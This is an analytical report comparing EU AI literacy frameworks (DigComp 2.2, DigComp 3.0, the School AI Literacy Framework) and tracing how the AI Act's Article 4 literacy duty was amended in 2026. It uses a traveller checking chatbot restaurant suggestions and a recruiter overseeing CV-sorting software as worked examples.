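Suppose someone planning a trip asks a chatbot for restaurants in an unfamiliar town and gets a fluent list of names, addresses and descriptions. The most relevant parts of the three frameworks would prepare them as follows.

| | DigComp 2.2 | DigComp 3.0, competence 1.2 | School AI Literacy Framework, "Engage with AI 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to know | AI text can be difficult to tell from human work | Plausible output may be wrong, and the user is responsible for checking it | Why AI output needs checking, and ways to check it |
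| What to do | Find the author or source and judge its credibility | Assess reliability, considering AI, personalisation and commercial interests | Compare the output with trusted sources and with what the task requires |
| How to decide | No specific guidance | Discard or discredit unreliable content | Accept, revise or reject the output, and justify the choice |
| Levels | None for the examples | Four | Three |

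A traveller who had learned only the DigComp 2.2 examples would look for the author of the list and find none. They might still check a few names, because the attitudes in competence 1.2 include willingness to check facts. But they would have no particular reason to suspect that a restaurant listed with an address and description does not exist.

DigComp 3.0 closes the most serious gap in the 2022 list. One of its learning outcomes is to recognise that AI systems may produce inaccurate output even if it seems plausible, and the next makes the human user responsible for checking it. Others cover how training data affect reliability and why it can be difficult to establish how a system arrived at a particular answer.

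However, the JRC placed both the warning and the responsibility for checking at Intermediate level. A learner at Basic level recognises that some sources and systems may be untrustworthy and that human and AI content can be hard to tell apart, and makes a basic assessment of reliability. A beginners' course that kept strictly to the Basic outcomes could therefore leave out the warning that chatbots make things up. Beginners use chatbots too, and this is one of the first things they should hear. The JRC encourages users to adapt the framework, and course designers should move these two outcomes down a level.

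Competence 1.2 also still leans towards knowledge. Learning outcomes across DigComp 3.0 are much better balanced than in the 2022 annex, with 42% classed as knowledge, 38% as skills and 20% as attitudes. But of the ten AI-explicit outcomes under competence 1.2, eight are knowledge, one is a skill and one is an attitude. The skill is to assess reliability critically while taking AI into account, and teachers have to work out what that involves. Several AI-implicit skills, such as rejecting unreliable sources, add some detail.

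The School AI Literacy Framework gives the most practical help. Its intermediate scenario resembles the traveller's problem. Pupils plan a tourist's visit to their own town, and the teacher gives them restaurant recommendations from an AI system. They use other sources to find out which recommendations are outdated, inaccurate or invented, then use their own knowledge to decide whether a visitor would enjoy the rest. In the basic scenario, pupils compare an AI solution to a mathematics problem with the method their teacher has shown them. In the advanced one, they check AI interpretations of a historical event against trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report.

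These exercises are easier than checking an answer in real life because the pupils know their own town, the teacher has already taught the mathematics, and everyone knows that the lesson is about finding mistakes. Outside school, people first have to decide whether an answer is worth checking. A wrong dose of medicine can do serious harm, unlike an invented restaurant, which wastes an evening. Neither competence 1.2 in DigComp 3.0 nor "Engage with AI 3" links the amount of checking to the harm a mistake could do, though such a rule would be useful for learners of any age.

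Most of what the traveller in the example has to do, such as finding a second source and deciding whether to trust it, is general digital competence. The main AI-specific part is knowing that a fluent, detailed answer may have no source behind it. This favours teaching AI literacy and general digital competence together, as long as the AI part is stated plainly, as it is in DigComp 3.0 but was not in DigComp 2.2. The argument for a separate subject is stronger for the "Shape AI" domain, where pupils study how training data affect a model, because ordinary lessons on digital skills rarely cover this.

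### Tests of what people learn

Cosgrove and Cachia distinguish intended learning outcomes, which describe what a learner should be able to do after a course, from achieved ones, which a learner has demonstrated. All the outcomes in DigComp 3.0 are intended. As with version 2.2, the JRC developed them by consulting experts and users and did not test them on learners. The final "validation" was a workshop in Seville in June 2025, where 34 outside participants and 12 Commission staff discussed the draft and sought broad agreement on it. Such a discussion cannot show whether a course at one level is harder than one at the level below.

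Cosgrove and Cachia warn that a strictly empirical approach to measurement could undervalue competences that are hard to observe. This is a fair point about attitudes such as caution, but it applies much less to judging AI output, which is quite easy to test. An assessor could give learners a set of chatbot answers, some false, let them use the internet, and count how many errors they find and how many correct answers they wrongly reject. Giving the test before and after a course, and also to a similar group that did not take the course, would show whether the course helped.

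Barna analysed DigComp's text and did not study learners. In 2025, Rubio-Gragera, Palacios-Rodríguez and Colomo-Magaña published a validation of an AI competence scale that they based on DigComp and designed for students outside universities. A validated scale is useful for comparing groups or tracking change, but validation tests the questionnaire, not whether teaching the 2022 statements makes anyone better at dealing with AI.

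There is little evidence on courses more generally. In a 2026 policy brief, the think tank interface writes that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 of the AI Act requires. A course could still improve people's judgement without meeting that legal standard. But employers and training providers who cite DigComp as proof that their courses work are claiming more than the framework can support.

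Better data on young people should come from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. The 2029 round will assess media and AI literacy for the first time, and the School AI Literacy Framework contributes to it, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The results should allow comparisons between countries, but they will not by themselves show which framework or teaching method caused any differences between them. They will also leave out adults, for whom the JRC mainly wrote the 2022 statements.

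## The AI literacy duty in the EU AI Act and the role of DigComp

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures on their staff's AI literacy. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes the EU as the first jurisdiction with a binding duty of this kind for the whole economy. The Act now also mentions DigComp, but gives it less weight than some summaries suggest.

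### The legal definition and the original duty

Under Article 3(56), AI literacy is what providers, deployers and affected persons need to know, understand and be able to do so that they can deploy AI systems in an informed way and are aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in a professional setting, so an employer whose staff work with a chatbot is a deployer, but someone who uses the same chatbot for personal purposes is not.

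Unlike DigComp's idea of competence, the definition leaves out attitudes and depends on each group's rights and obligations under the Act, so literacy means something different for a software company than for a job applicant. Its wording about deployment fits affected persons badly, since an applicant whose CV goes through a sorting program does not deploy anything.

Article 4 is narrower than the definition. In its original form, it applied to the staff of providers and deployers and to anyone else who ran or used AI systems for them. Providers and deployers had to act, "to their best extent", so that these people reached a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They had to consider what these people already knew, and where and on whom they would use the systems. The article did not require anyone to teach the affected persons.

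### The Commission's guidance and the remaining doubts

The Commission published questions and answers on the duty in 2025. It accepted an organisation's own records of training and other measures as documentation, and did not prescribe a course or require a certificate. According to one answer, a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text has to comply, and should tell those employees about specific risks such as invented facts. The Commission also keeps a repository of organisations' existing practices, compiled from two surveys, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Copying a practice from it does not prove compliance.

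This flexibility suited organisations with very different uses of AI, but it left them without a test of what was "sufficient". Contractors could clearly fall under the duty, but it was uncertain how far an organisation had to go in training another company's staff. A little-noticed exemption in Article 2(12), included in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, puts free and open-source AI systems outside the Act's scope unless they are high-risk or come under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. Read literally, this exemption could free an employer from the literacy duty for some open-source tools, although people using those tools need the same knowledge.

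The penalties for breaching Article 4 were also uncertain. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of certain provisions, but Article 4 is not among them. Member States set the penalties for other breaches, so one country could fine an employer for neglect that another country ignores. National market surveillance authorities were due to begin enforcement in August 2026. Because the new wording took effect a few days earlier, they had practically no opportunity to enforce the old wording.

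### From duty to encouragement and back

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the duty from providers and deployers. Instead, the Commission and the Member States would "encourage" them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. In the proposed recital, the Commission argued that a one-size-fits-all duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. It referred to data on this burden but gave no figures in the recital.

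The Council largely accepted this approach on 13 March 2026, according to *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). On 26 March, Parliament adopted a different position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, which the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* summarises. Parliament would keep the obligation but lower the standard, so that organisations would have to support the improvement of AI literacy without having to guarantee that any individual reached a particular level. The Commission had kept the demanding standard but made it voluntary.

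Parliament's version largely prevailed in the provisional agreement of 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the final vote on 16 June was 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Both votes covered a package that also postponed the rules on high-risk systems and banned "nudification" apps, so they are poor evidence of how much support the literacy duty had. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has been in force since 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new texts together, and the table adds the Commission's rejected proposal.

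| | Original Article 4 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | The Commission and Member States | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level" | Take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy |
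| Level for each individual | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No duty to guarantee "any specific level" |
| Public support | Not mentioned | Encouragement only | The Commission and Member States must support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples |
| AI Board | No role | No role in the article | Must adopt recommendations |

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", as opposed to a purely voluntary model. An organisation has to make an effort but does not have to achieve a result. The change is smaller than the headline wording suggests, because "to their best extent" already allowed for imperfect results. However, the new version removes the benchmark of sufficient staff literacy, so an authority can now ask only whether the organisation took suitable measures.

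The duty still rules out some token efforts, because the organisation must consider its staff's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom it uses the system. A general video about the history of AI would be hard to defend as the only measure for staff who decide on loans. But the law does not specify how much training is enough, and an employer can comply even if some employees learn very little.

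### Where DigComp appears in the law

*EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the German learning platform KI-Campus (AI Campus), reports that the amended rules name DigComp and the School AI Literacy Framework. It presents them as reference points for recommendations by the AI Board, the body of Member State representatives that advises on the Act. This is roughly right, but it combines two passages with different legal force.

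The binding passage, Article 4(3) in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Board to issue recommendations that help the Commission and Member States promote AI literacy, and to take "European competence frameworks" into account when writing them. The article does not name any framework. DigComp appears only in recital 8 of the amending regulation, which lists it and the School AI Literacy Framework as examples of frameworks that the Commission and Member States "could take into account" when they support organisations.

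Recitals explain why legislators adopted a law. They are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The recital therefore makes DigComp an obvious candidate when the Board decides which frameworks to consider, but it does not require the Board to follow DigComp or employers to use it. A company can comply with Article 4 without using DigComp, and teaching all 73 AI statements does not guarantee compliance, since they may have little to do with the systems its staff use.

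DigComp entered the text through the Council. A table from the negotiations, dated 8 May 2026, sets out the European Parliament and Council positions beside the Commission's proposal. In the Council's recital, DigComp and its related frameworks for educators and organisations "should be taken into account". The agreed version weakened "should" to "could" and replaced the related frameworks with the one for schools. A school framework is an odd choice for a duty about staff, although its exercises in supervising AI could be adapted for adults.

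The recital does not specify an edition. It uses the title of version 2.2, "Digital Competence Framework for Citizens", rather than that of version 3.0, "European Digital Competence Framework", but probably only because the older name is more familiar. DigComp 3.0 had been out for more than three months when the Council agreed its position, and a reference without an edition most naturally means the current one. The recital is therefore weak support for relying on the 2022 statements.

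Negotiators also dropped Parliament's proposal that Article 4 require the Commission and Member States to encourage AI literacy among the general population. That provision would have suited DigComp better, since the JRC wrote the framework for that audience. The final article covers only support for providers and deployers. The draft recital of 8 May still mentioned wider measures for learners, students and citizens, but the adopted recital does not.

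The Board has met twice since the new Article 4 took effect. On 17 September it discussed enforcement, the next steps for the AI Act and cybersecurity, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes a discussion of recent technology and policy on 18 November. The Board does not appear to have issued its literacy recommendations by early December, and Article 4 sets no deadline for them. DigComp's legal role is only a possibility until the Board issues them.

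### A recruiter who uses CV-sorting software

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job. Its recruiter uses software that scores each CV and shows her the 30 with the highest scores. The company is the deployer, the firm that sells the software is the provider, and the applicants are affected persons. Under Article 4, the company has to take measures to support the recruiter's AI literacy.

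Four statements from the 2022 annex are useful to her. AI 49 and AI 50 concern biased data and opaque algorithms, so they give her reason to suspect that the software may prefer people who resemble those the company hired before, and that a score may come without a usable explanation. AI 63 concerns AI that makes decisions about people's lives, and CV-sorting software is a typical example. Despite its legal gaps, she can learn from AI 64 that applicants have rights when software makes the decision. If nobody looks at the 370 lower-ranked CVs, the company may in effect be rejecting people automatically, and she should ask whether data protection law allows it.

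These four statements would make her cautious, but she could know them all and still not know what to do, because they don't describe how this particular program fails. It might misread CVs with two columns, mark down a career break or fail to recognise a foreign qualification. She needs the provider's instructions, the results of any tests and some practice with real applications. As a simple check, she could read a random sample of the rejected CVs each week without seeing their scores, then compare her judgement with the scores. If she keeps finding good candidates among the rejected, she needs to know whom to tell and whether she may stop using the ranking.

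The annex also omits the special rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Employers that use such software will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The Council wanted Article 4 to refer to these training duties. Negotiators dropped the reference, but the duties remain elsewhere in the Act.

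They do not apply yet. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the AI Act's main training requirement for the recruiter, and it is now weaker than before. An employer that waits until late 2027 to train her would leave applicants exposed for a year to software she has not been taught to oversee. It would be wiser to start now and base the training on the future oversight duties.

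Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply this ban to recruitment. If the provider offers an extra module that judges applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews, the recruiter has to know that the company must refuse it. The closest statement in the annex, AI 09 on mood detection, contains only a caution about such systems. That was reasonable in 2022, before the ban existed, but someone who learned only this might try the module and monitor its accuracy.

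DigComp 3.0 would help the recruiter a little more, because it makes users responsible for checking plausible output. But adding more general statements would not solve the problem, because a framework for the whole population cannot describe every employer's software.

### Three tiers or a common baseline

Interface proposed a way to divide this work in August 2026. It calls DigComp 3.0 and the School AI Literacy Framework a "strong foundation", but argues that they describe what people might learn without showing an employer who needs which part. It therefore sorts staff into three tiers by what they do with AI and how serious the consequences are, regardless of seniority or job title. Staff in higher tiers also need the content of the lower ones.

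| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they learn | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All relevant staff, contractors and service providers | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, common risks and whom to tell about problems | Awareness training or an equivalent measure |
| L1 | People whose job requires them to use AI | The limits of their own systems, how to prompt them and check output, and the relevant legal duties | Training on each system, with written reasons for the choice |
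| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to monitor the system, detect faults and bias, intervene, and recognise prohibited uses | An assessment of competence and the oversight role, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

Interface puts recruitment screening in L2, which covers almost everything missing from the recruiter's 2022 statements. A colleague who writes advertisements with a chatbot every day would be in L1, and one who occasionally asks it to shorten an email would stay in L0. This is a sensible use of training time, and it follows from Article 4, which makes the right measures depend on people's knowledge, the context and those affected.

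The weakness is that an employer may assign tiers by product, when they should depend on the task. If the recruiter pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten, she is doing much the same task as with the specialised software. Interface classifies chatbots as L1 when they are integral to a job and L0 when their use is incidental. Its principle about consequences suggests L2 for the recruiter, but a busy employer who sees "chatbot" in the list of examples could easily miss this. Interface also bases its case on the wording of the law and existing standards and does not report a trial with employers, so nobody yet knows whether the tiers lead to better decisions than a single course.

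Others give more weight to what everyone should know. Before Parliament voted, the European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* argued that the public and private sectors should both help build AI literacy across society. The Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) announced conclusions on 19 November about giving citizens at all stages of life the skills to engage critically and responsibly with AI. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026) reported that ministers urged Member States to use existing EU frameworks when they write or update curricula. Council conclusions express a political commitment and do not bind employers.

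The best argument for a common baseline is that role-based tiers cover only people who have a role in the organisation. The 400 applicants do not work for the company, so none of its tiers cover them, and Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them. They still need to know that software may have ranked them and that they may be able to ask for a person to review a rejection. Schools, libraries and public courses can teach this, and DigComp was made for such uses.

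A baseline is also practical for employers with little experience of AI. Interface cites Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large enterprises, so many smaller ones will be new to AI. They could start with a shared course instead of writing their own, and staff who change jobs would not have to start again.

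Interface's L0 is already a common baseline, and Interface suggests taking its content from DigComp 3.0, so the two approaches conflict mainly over time and money. Public authorities should pay for the general part, since it is the same everywhere and people keep what they learn when they leave a job. Only the employer and the provider can teach the recruiter how her software fails. If the company has one day for her training, she should spend about an hour on general AI literacy and the rest on the program that sorts the CVs.

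A certificate would be premature for either approach. The UK awards a government-backed digital badge for short AI courses that it checks against a national benchmark. Interface recommends that the EU first develop a validated way to measure AI literacy at work, because certification now could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. It cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the existing validated scales were made for students and general populations. Employers can already test the skill that matters most in the recruiter's case by giving her CVs that the software has ranked wrongly and seeing whether she notices.
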